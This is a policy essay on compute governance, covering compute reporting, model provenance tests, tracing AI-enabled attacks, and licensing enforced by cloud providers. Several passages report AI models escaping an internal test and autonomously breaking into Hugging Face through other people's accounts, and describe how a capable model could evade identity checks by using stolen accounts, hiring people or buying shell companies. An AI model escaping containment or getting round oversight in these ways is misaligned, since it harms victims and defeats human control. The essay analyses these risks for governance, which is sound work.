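The best evidence that a second record changes behaviour comes from income tax. Employers and banks report what they pay people, and the tax office compares this with what those people declare. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

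The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported, but almost none on income that a third party had reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on how much third-party-reported income they declared, presumably because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

American figures show the same pattern. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, people report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income that has little or no third-party reporting. Individuals were projected to underreport their 2022 income tax by $381 billion, with $179 billion of that coming from income with little or no third-party reporting, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The projections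 are based largely on audits of tax years 2014 to 2016.

Neither country chose at random which income third parties would report. Self-employed people have more chances to hide income than employees do, regardless of third-party reporting. American employers also withhold tax from wages, and the IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher still when they do. So the difference between 99 percent accuracy and 55 percent misreporting overstates the effect of reporting alone. The Danish letters are stronger evidence because the authority chose their recipients at random.

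Some of the conditions behind this success also hold for compute. Employers and cloud providers both keep the relevant records anyway, and both have little reason to understate them. An employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, and a cloud provider wants to bill for every hour.

But an employer reports the number that belongs on the tax return, whereas a provider reports chip-hours, from which the developer still has to subtract its other uses. The developer can overstate those uses, much as a shopkeeper can exaggerate expenses even if the tax office sees every card payment the shop received. Tax offices also match reports by a number that identifies each taxpayer, and cloud customers have no such number shared across providers.

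The tax evidence suggests that developers would be fairly honest about their total chip-hours if they knew that the regulator had the bills. It gives much less reason to trust how they divide that total between training and everything else. Third-party reports would also save a regulator less work than they save a tax office. A tax office uses them because it cannot audit millions of people, but a regulator that oversees 15 frontier models a year could examine every one.

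### When the provider owns part of the developer

The tax comparison assumes that the third party is independent. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many prominent AI developers were large cloud companies or had partnerships with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. All three cloud companies have invested in their partners. American and British competition authorities were looking into such relationships at the time.

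A provider that owns a quarter of a developer bears about a quarter of the cost of any new duty on it, so it has some reason to help the developer stay below a threshold. Falsifying the chip-hours would be risky, because the same invoices appear as revenue in the provider's accounts and as costs in the developer's, and auditors and tax offices look at both. The provider could much more easily resolve doubtful cases in the developer's favour, for instance by labelling a job as inference or by not following up an odd reading. A regulator should therefore ask a provider with a stake in the developer for the underlying records, including which machines it allocated, when, and how it connected them, and either classify the jobs itself or have an outside auditor do so.

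If the provider and the developer are the same company, there may be no invoice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that owns its data center and claims to use 80 percent of its computing for inference and 20 percent for training, when all of it is going to one training run. The developer would be reporting a fifth of its actual training compute. It could also report one long run as several unrelated ones.

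Other companies still have some records of such a site. A chip maker knows how many chips it sold to the owner, and an electricity company knows how much power the site used. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could require chip vendors to disclose large sales, which would help identify who owns the big clusters. Like a cloud bill, these records show the most compute the developer could have used, but not how the developer divided that compute.

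FlexHEG, an early-stage proposal for chips that keep a record of their own computing, is meant to catch such false claims. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the chips' log would also have to record data entering the cluster from outside, because a developer could do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as ordinary training data.

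### Other ways to check a developer's figure

The easiest check is to make the developer calculate its total twice, once from the hardware it used and once from the model's design. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than a detailed calculation from the model's design. Estimates from hardware and from design usually agree less closely and can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only an implausibly large gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of a breach. The check will find careless mistakes, but a developer that lies deliberately can make the two totals agree. If it trained a 500-billion-parameter model on 47 trillion tokens, it could report 30 trillion and reduce the chip-hours to match. Both methods would then give 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^26.

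Outsiders can make their own estimates of training compute, and Epoch AI keeps a database of them. These estimates are most reliable when the developer has published the number of chips or the size of the model and its data, but then they also depend on the developer's honesty. When a developer publishes nothing, an outsider can estimate compute from the model's test scores, since models trained with more compute usually do better. Erben and colleagues would use this relationship to find models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute. Distillation and better training methods can also raise a model's scores for a given amount of compute, so a high score is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the developer underreported.

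Energy use gives another estimate of chip-hours. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 63 million chip-hours behind 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 88 gigawatt-hours, and the full 176 million chip-hours would take about 246 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 246 gigawatt-hours would again be only a total, which the official would still have to divide up.

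An employee can tell the regulator how the developer actually divided that total. Someone on the training team knows whether the company continued from the "failed" run or discarded it, which the regulator can't learn from bills or meter readings. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and Erben and colleagues want this protection to extend in practice to employees of both cloud providers and developers.

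Inspectors can answer the same question through an audit, without waiting for a volunteer. With access to the developer's training logs and saved versions of the model, they could trace which runs led to the finished model and compare the dates and machines with the provider's records. Having those records makes inspectors harder to deceive, because a forged log would have to match the chip-hours the provider had already billed. The Commission can now fine developers that break the rules, though Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

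## Tracing harmful models and attacks to the people behind them

After a cyberattack, an investigator may have only a list of network addresses, or a copy of a model that nobody admits to making. Heim and colleagues expect cloud records to help identify who was responsible, because the records connect computing to a real person or company. But different people or companies may have trained the model, removed its safeguards, and run it in the attack.

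### Who trained the model

Developers usually put their names on their models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.2 under its own name. If someone misuses that model, a cloud provider's records of the training run would identify only Z.ai, whose name is already on the download page.

The records could matter if a model turns up without a name, or if its suspected maker denies having trained it. Suppose police find the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on a seized server. The files show the model's size but not how much data its developer used. If it was 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

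**6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

At 40 percent utilization this takes about 4.4 million H100-hours, or $11 million at $2.50 an hour. Few customers spend that much on a single project, so providers could draw up a fairly short list of companies for investigators to question. The list would leave out any developer that owned its chips or rented them from a provider beyond the investigators' reach. If someone had stolen the weights, the list might lead investigators only to the company that trained the model.

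### How to connect a model to its source

Investigators who suspect that a model was derived from a particular source model can test for this by looking for a watermark, a hidden signal in the model's weights or behaviour. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains that the developer has to insert a watermark before release, so this method doesn't work for models already released without one. Investigators can also look for a fingerprint, which doesn't have to be inserted because it relies on traits the model acquired in ordinary training.

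If investigators have the weights, they can compare the numbers inside the two models directly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes such tests as highly reliable. In *SELF* (2025), a fingerprint of this type still matched Meta's Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage the model's performance. But investigators often have access only to a chatbot, not to its weights.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, built a multiple-choice test to tell whether a model comes from the same family as a source model. They picked questions on which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. A model that makes the same unusual mistakes is probably related. In one example with 40 such questions, a descendant of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with it on 39, while a model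 from a separate Qwen line agreed on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the scores were much closer, at 32 and 21.

Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8 percent of related pairs and wrongly matched 1 percent of unrelated ones. An investigator who compared a model of unknown origin with 500 unrelated ones would expect about five false matches, so the test is better suited to checking one suspected source than to a broad search. The test also needs the source model's internal scores for each answer, so the developer of a closed model would have to help.

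*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for searching among many candidates. It measures how closely each candidate's answers resemble the suspect model's. If the best match is closer than chance would explain, the method sets that candidate aside as a likely ancestor and tests the rest again, until no remaining candidate passes the test. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96 percent of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, which is far fewer than frontier models have.

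Both tests identify a related model. A method by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, goes further and links a model to one particular training run. Language models remember text better if they saw it late in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is unique to the run. The researchers therefore calculated:

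**correlation between how probable the suspect model finds each training text and when the run used that text**

An unrelated model should show no correlation, even if its developer trained it on the same texts in a different order. The researchers tested the method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less.

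They also adapted the method to work when the investigator has only text that the suspect model wrote. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the developer has to repeat perhaps the last 1 percent of its training run on reshuffled data. For the 70-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example, each repeat would cost about $1.75 million. A cheaper version needs several hundred thousand tokens.

This test requires the developer's record of its data order, so the investigator must already have a suspect who cooperates or whose files a court has ordered searched. A cloud bill could then support the result by showing that the developer rented enough chips on the dates in its training log.

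The figures for the multiple-choice test apply to suspect models that nobody has altered to evade it. The fingerprint in *SELF* survived fine-tuning meant to hide the model's origin, but that test needs the weights. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, taking the position of a dishonest company hosting a stolen model. They bypassed all ten completely while keeping the models useful to ordinary users. A match is therefore much better evidence of a model's origin than the absence of one.

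### Who modified it

A lineage test can show that a harmful model started as Llama, for example, but not which of the many people who downloaded Llama changed it.

Fine-tuning is also too small a job to stand out in a provider's records. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 30 H100-hours, or $75. Any compute threshold designed for frontier training would be more than 100,000 times too high to catch it. A person with a few chips at home or in an office could also do it without a provider.

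The person is easier to trace if they shared the modified model. The website that hosts it has an account name, the dates of the uploads and probably the network address they came from. If the address belongs to a rented machine, the investigator can give the cloud provider the address and time, and the provider can look up who was renting the machine. The investigator could not have found the customer by searching bills for suspicious amounts of computing.

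If the person kept the model private, investigators can usually trace it no further than the download of the original weights. A website may log the addresses that downloaded them, but a popular model has far too many downloads for the log to narrow the search. People also share copies with each other.

### Who ran it in an attack

An attacker who uses a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, is a customer of the AI company, which has the attacker's account, payment details and perhaps conversations. The cloud provider sees only the AI company's account, so identifying cloud customers does almost nothing to help trace the attacker.

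Cloud records become useful when the attacker runs an open-weight model on rented chips. But the attacker can send the model's commands through other machines, often at other companies, in which case the victim sees only the address of the last one. Cloud providers also reassign addresses, sometimes within minutes, so the investigator needs the exact time of the attack as well as the address.

Stolen accounts are probably the biggest obstacle to tracing. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026) reports that Google found China-linked hackers running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into. This gave the hackers their victims' computing power and reduced outside monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets in stolen credentials for AI models, and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds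 of thousands of dollars.

When a criminal uses a stolen account, the name on it belongs to a victim, even if the provider verified its customer perfectly. Stricter identity checks could even raise the price of stolen accounts, because criminals would find it harder to open new ones. Login records are more useful than the name in these cases, because they may show that someone entered the account from an unfamiliar address, which gives the investigator another machine to trace.

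If the attacker rented through a foreign reseller that doesn't identify its customers, the trail may end with the reseller's name.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced

A victim's own records can reveal much about an attack without identifying the model behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion that month. From these it reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model this was, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

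Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker had been a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on the company's systems and investigated. Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

The evidence that identified the source therefore came from OpenAI, the company that ran the models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, who might eventually have traced it to OpenAI through network addresses and account records. This would have been slow because the models had worked through many short-lived computing environments and used four accounts belonging to other people. If the police had requested the name behind the account used to relay traffic, they would have identified someone who had no part in the attack.

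Even if a cloud provider had led the police to OpenAI, the provider's records would probably not have shown which model was responsible, or that the attack came from a test that had gone wrong. OpenAI is also so well known that nobody would need a passport or company register to identify it.

OpenAI's admission is credible because the company had little to gain from a false confession. Its account of what the models did deserves more scrutiny. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check that account, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's report on the incident.

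A criminal would not have come forward, and an open-weight model can leave little evidence with outsiders. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack data, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and none of the data left its systems. An attacker could run a model just as privately, and no AI company would have a log of what the model did.

### Getting the records before they disappear

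In the United States, the Stored Communications Act sets out most of the ways for the government to obtain a cloud provider's records.

| Legal step | What the investigator gets | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation request | No records yet, but the provider must keep what it has | Lasts 90 days; a renewed request adds 90 |
| Subpoena | Name, address, login times, network addresses, payment details | Usually days or weeks |
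| Court order | Other account records, such as detailed usage logs | Usually weeks |
| Warrant | The customer's stored files as well | Usually weeks |
| Request to another country | Depends on that country's law | About 10 months on average, by a 2013 estimate |

An investigator needs more evidence for a court order than for a subpoena, and more still for a warrant. Relevance to the investigation is generally enough for a subpoena. A court order requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, and a warrant requires probable cause. A subpoena often covers what the investigator needs to trace an attacker.

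The ten-month figure comes from a review group that President Obama appointed, and it refers to foreign governments' requests to the United States. Some countries now have faster routes. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over records it controls even if they are stored abroad, and British and Australian authorities can send certain orders directly to American providers. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order records from a provider in another, with a deadline of 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. None of this helps much when the provider is in a country that doesn't cooperate.

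Providers keep different records for different periods. They usually keep billing records for years because of tax and accounting rules. By default, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure let customers look back over 90 days of changes to their accounts. Google Cloud keeps its main administrative log for 400 days but many records of access to data for only 30. Customers can see these logs, but providers publish much less about how long they keep their internal records of who held which network address. If a customer deletes a rented machine, anything stored only on it is normally lost.

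BIS's 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep customers' identification records for two years after an account was closed or last used. But those records are of little use for tracing an attack if the log linking the customer to an IP address no longer exists.

Suppose an attacker connects through four rented machines in a row, each from a different provider that keeps its logs for 90 days. The victim notices the attack after 30 days, and each of the first three providers takes 21 days to answer a subpoena:

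**30 + 3 × 21 = 93 days**

The investigator finds out about the fourth provider three days after it deleted the evidence. A preservation request can't prevent the deletion, because the investigator doesn't yet know where to send one. Faster detection helps more, since the investigator would reach the fourth provider on day 70 if the victim noticed the attack within a week.

When investigators know the provider but it is abroad, an early request to preserve its data can make up for a slow legal process. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must be able to preserve data for at least 60 days at another member's request. If a formal request for the data follows, they must keep the data until they decide on it. China and Russia are not members.

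### How investigators use bank records

Investigators have searched bank customers' records for decades, which gives some idea of how they might use a similar system for compute. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimated that 96 percent of law enforcement agencies with direct access to reports of cash transactions above $10,000 had used them since 2021, and that 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Yet of the 167 million reports filed over ten years, agencies had opened only 5.4 percent through FinCEN's search portal.

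The two findings are compatible because investigators mostly use the database to look up people they already suspect. Few investigations begin with a cash report. The IRS's criminal investigation branch started about 35 cases a year that way between 2020 and 2022.

Use is higher when other types of bank reports are included. The IRS (2026) searched bank filings in 94 percent of its criminal cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and 11.7 percent of its investigations started directly from a filing. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

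The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, is unimpressed with the data's usefulness. It reports that a former FinCEN director was delighted to hear that the FBI used the data, then learned that agents considered it a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Cato compares this to a phone book. That is a fair objection to a system that costs banks billions of dollars, but a verified name and address would help an investigator who has only an account number and a network address.

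It is much harder to tell whether the reports lead to more convictions. The IRS cites a 98 percent conviction rate in cases that used bank filings, but it searches the filings in nearly every case, which leaves few cases without them for comparison. Prosecutors also tend to bring cases they expect to win. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. In the 2024 survey, only 13 percent of agencies tracked their use of cash reports. Of the 23 agencies that described how they tracked it, two measured results such as convictions.

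The survey also estimated that, without the cash reports, 91 percent of agencies could have used the banks' own records, and 51 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Much of the benefit for tracing may therefore come from having cloud providers keep good records and answer legal requests, without reporting every customer to the government. But investigators would have to know which provider to ask, whereas they could search a central database by name.

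Access is also uneven. GAO found that 21 of the 50 largest American police departments had no direct access to the database, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Agencies without direct access can ask for a search, but few local agencies did. Similarly, a small police force investigating an AI-enabled attack on a local hospital might have the legal power to demand cloud records but not know how to use them.

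### Whether the prospect of being traced deters

Bank customers respond to surveillance, but some do so by trying to evade it. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Banks reported more than 900,000 cases a year in which customers seemed to be splitting up transactions for this reason. Splitting transactions is itself suspicious, and many officials thought it made criminals easier to catch by other means. Agencies opened reports of suspected splitting more than 450,000 times a year.

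Attackers who want to avoid an identity check could steal an account, rent from a careless foreign provider or buy their own chips. Each of these takes more money, time or skill than giving a false name, so checks would probably deter some casual offenders. Using a stolen account may also expose the attacker when the owner sees the bill.

Compulsory registration of prepaid mobile phone cards is a close parallel to identifying cloud customers, because it also attaches a name to a service that criminals want to use anonymously. Mexico introduced it in 2009 and repealed it about three years later, after it failed to help against crime. The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, reported in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduced crime. Operators have a reason to dislike registration because they pay for it, but governments have had many years to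 produce evidence that it reduces crime.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after investigators identify someone. Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of punishment. A hacker working for a government that won't extradite them may not mind being identified, but a company with offices, customers and investors has much more to lose. Its name is also the easiest to verify.

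No person planned the attack on Hugging Face, so the threat of being traced could not have deterred anyone from planning it. That threat can still give AI companies a reason to contain their tests properly and keep logs of what their models did.

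## Enforcing licences and safety duties by refusing compute

Governments could also use cloud providers to prevent or halt training runs. A regulator would license developers of frontier models, and providers would refuse large amounts of compute to anyone without a licence. American law doesn't require this today. Several proposals since 2024 contain parts of the idea, but most place the duties on developers and require little of providers.

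### How a refusal would work

The regulator first gives each developer a status, such as licensed, suspended or refused. When a provider receives a large order, it identifies the customer, checks its status, and either supplies the compute or refuses the order. Heim and colleagues also suggest a lighter version, in which the provider withholds compute above a threshold until the developer proves it has notified the government of the run. They compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

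Providers close accounts routinely, so refusing service is easy. Checking whether a licence covers a customer's job can be harder. If the licence is issued to a company, the provider only has to match the customer's name. But if it is issued for a particular model, the provider would have to know which model the customer is training. Providers can't see this, so a developer licensed to train one model could use the same chips to train another.

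A regulator could avoid this problem by licensing an amount of computing. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the provider would allow about 70 million H100-hours, assuming 40 percent utilization, and then cut off the account regardless of what the developer was running. The limit would be approximate because utilization varies.

A provider can limit a customer's service without cutting it off entirely. Heim and colleagues mention slowing the customer's work, providing fewer chips or stopping only the suspicious job, much as a bank holds a single payment for review.

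### Before the contract, under it, or in the middle of a run

Checking a customer before service starts does the least damage if the check goes wrong. If a developer reserves 50,000 H100s 90 days before it needs them, it has that time to correct a mistake or appeal, and no machines stand idle. But the check only covers what the provider knows at that point. The customer could say it wants the chips to run a finished model and then train a new one, or it could lose its licence later.

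To cover later changes, the contract requires the customer to keep its licence and declare any large training run, and lets the provider cut off a customer that does not. This also protects the provider from a claim for breach of contract. The provider still has to find out that a customer has lost its licence. If it checks the register once a month, a developer that loses its licence the day after a check could complete half of a 58-day run before the provider noticed. A regulator could prevent this by notifying all large providers on the day it withdraws a licence.

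In an emergency, the regulator could order the provider to stop a run in progress. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 50,000 idle H100s cost $3 million a day. The developer would probably lose little of the computation, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. But it could use a saved copy to continue the run elsewhere, unless the order also blocked access to the stored files and went to every other large provider. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes.

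Cloud providers can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, Amazon Web Services gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before taking it offline for failing to remove violent posts. A federal judge declined to order the service restored, and Parler returned with another host about five weeks later. Replacing 50,000 chips on one network would be much harder than replacing Parler's ordinary servers, so a refusal could delay a frontier training run for longer.

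### What the 2024 proposals asked of providers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have given providers the most detailed duties. It would have created no licence, but it would have required developers to write safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale, log the IP addresses and times of access, and keep records for seven years.

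The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, but the bill did not specify when the operator should do so. It also did not expressly require an operator to refuse service after learning that a customer had no safety plan. The bill capped the fine for an operator's first violation at $50,000, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would earn the operator about $175 million at the price assumed here.

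The definition of a cluster could also have missed some frontier runs. It required a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of 50,000, enough for the 58-day run, would have been too small at either speed, unless officials used the doubled speeds that NVIDIA quotes for sparse calculations.

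Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, leaves out the cluster duties.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed combining licences for AI developers with customer checks by compute providers. Developers would have needed a licence to release a frontier model. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of compute would have had to vet their customers and report large purchases or use to the licensing agency.

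The bill that followed in December, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), replaced the licence with a power to ban the deployment of a model. A developer would have had to test its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and forbidden its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model would have faced up to 10 years in prison.

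The bill would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and their owners, and to report any that might threaten national security. It would not have required them to identify American customers, or to refuse compute to a developer whose model the office had forbidden. The bill also defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a developer could have kept training a forbidden model or using it internally.

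### What the 2026 proposals ask of providers

A British proposal comes closest to making data centers enforce a government's decision. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment put forward by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow ministers to be given the power to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

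With good records of which customer uses which machines, a cloud operator could stop only the dangerous system. Without them, a minister could still have the whole data centre switched off, but that would also cut off every other customer there.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) targets companies that offer models to others. After an incident such as a model interfering with an order to shut it down, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to suspend users or turn the model off. The bill covers models whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. A cloud company that serves such a model to customers could be covered, but one that only rents out the machines probably would not be, because it doesn't operate the model.

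The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test, so it is debatable whether the definition would have covered that attack, which supporters cite as a reason for the bill.

The US government has already cut off access to a model without help from a compute provider. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) attributes the restriction to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer that obeys the government can close access to its own model, so the government needs the compute provider only if the developer refuses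 or can't be reached.

A bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

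Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, a provider couldn't tell a forbidden system from a permitted one by looking at its customer. A temporary pause would be easier to enforce through providers, because they could refuse every training run above a certain size without checking a list of licences. The sponsors' summary doesn't give providers that job, but it describes a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to violate or circumvent the ban, which might include a provider that knowingly helps.

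Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause but wants Congress to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days.

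All five elements apply to developers. A provider could help block a training run by withholding chips, but it could do little to enforce the wait. During those 60 to 90 days, the developer could lawfully run the new model for its customers, and a request to improve the code for the next training run looks much like any other request on the provider's meters. The outside evaluators would therefore be far better placed to notice a violation.

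| Proposal | What the government could do | What compute providers would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Sue developers and cluster operators | Identify large customers and be able to shut them down |
| Senate bill (December 2024) | Forbid deployment | Identify foreign customers and report risky ones |
| UK amendment (2026) | Shut down a data center or an AI system in it | Install the means and hold drills |
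| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Order a company to limit or stop its model | Nothing, if they only rent out machines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Ban, pause and approve systems | No role in the sponsors' summary |
| Amodei's outline (2026) | Block risky training and impose a wait | No specific role |

### When the customer is an AI system

Refusing compute could also contain an AI system that acts without human control, such as the self-copying model that Egan and Heim imagine. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not honestly pass a check that admits only legitimate legal entities.

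This requires identity checks on much smaller customers than a licensing scheme does. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two servers with eight chips each would be enough. Renting them costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, and an order of that size is far below any threshold designed for frontier training. The 2024 BIS proposal had no threshold and would have covered such an order, but it would have required providers to verify only foreign customers.

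A capable model might also get around the check. It could use someone else's account, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did. It could also pay a person to open one, or write to firms that sell shell companies until one sold to it without asking questions. Identity checks would still make this slower and riskier for the model, because each route involves a person who might notice.

Identity checks are less useful when an AI agent rents machines for a real customer. If a software company gives an agent its account credentials, the provider may be unable to tell the agent's orders from an employee's, even though the company has passed every check. Suppose the company expects the agent to spend about $1,000 a day, but the agent starts renting 400 H100s at $24,000 a day. The provider's records correctly name the company, but they don't show whether anyone there approved the order.

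With a verified name, the provider knows whom to call and investigators know whom to hold responsible. To prevent the order, the company would have to limit what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes giving agents their own digital credentials, linked to the user who authorized them and the limits that user set. A provider could then automatically reject an order above $1,000, or ask a person at the company to confirm it through a channel the agent doesn't control.

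### Mistakes, and the right to a hearing

A mistaken refusal could halt lawful work worth millions of dollars a day. The risk is greatest if the provider acts on its own technical signals. In the earlier example of a careful provider with 500 large customers, automatic cut-offs would affect about 15 innocent companies. A provider could instead use such a signal to start an inquiry, and let an official who has seen the evidence decide whether to cut the customer off.

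Stopping a model that is already in use can also harm people who depend on it. Regulators drafting rules under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and could require companies to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Companies that received an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data to help investigators work out what went wrong.

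The proposals differ in how a company can challenge a decision. Under the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, a developer would receive an explanation and could request a second review and then an appeal, each lasting up to 90 days. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. At $3 million a day, those five days would cost the user of 50,000 chips $15 million. The British amendment would require written reasons and let the High Court award compensation.

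American constitutional law generally requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property, but lets officials act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. Those limits don't bind a private provider enforcing its own terms. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A smaller customer might not have had the lawyers to get such a quick result.

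Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also write AI safety conditions into their terms and enforce them themselves. That would be faster than legislation, but it would give a provider power over its competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. It is hard to prove that a provider refused a rival unfairly, and harder if the provider only delayed the rival's order on the pretext of checking documents. The regulator could reduce this risk by deciding each developer's status itself, setting deadlines for checks and requiring providers to record every refusal or delay.

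### What banks did with risky customers

Banks that face penalties for serving the wrong customer sometimes drop whole groups of customers, a practice called de-risking. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28 percent of money transfer companies and 45 percent of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. GAO (2018) estimated that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and that 80 percent had limited or refused accounts for some types of customer because those customers drew extra scrutiny from regulators.

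Two-thirds of American charities working abroad also had difficulties with their banks, according to *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Charity & Security Network, 2017). Delayed transfers affected 37 percent and closed accounts only 6 percent, so counting only closures would miss most of the problem.

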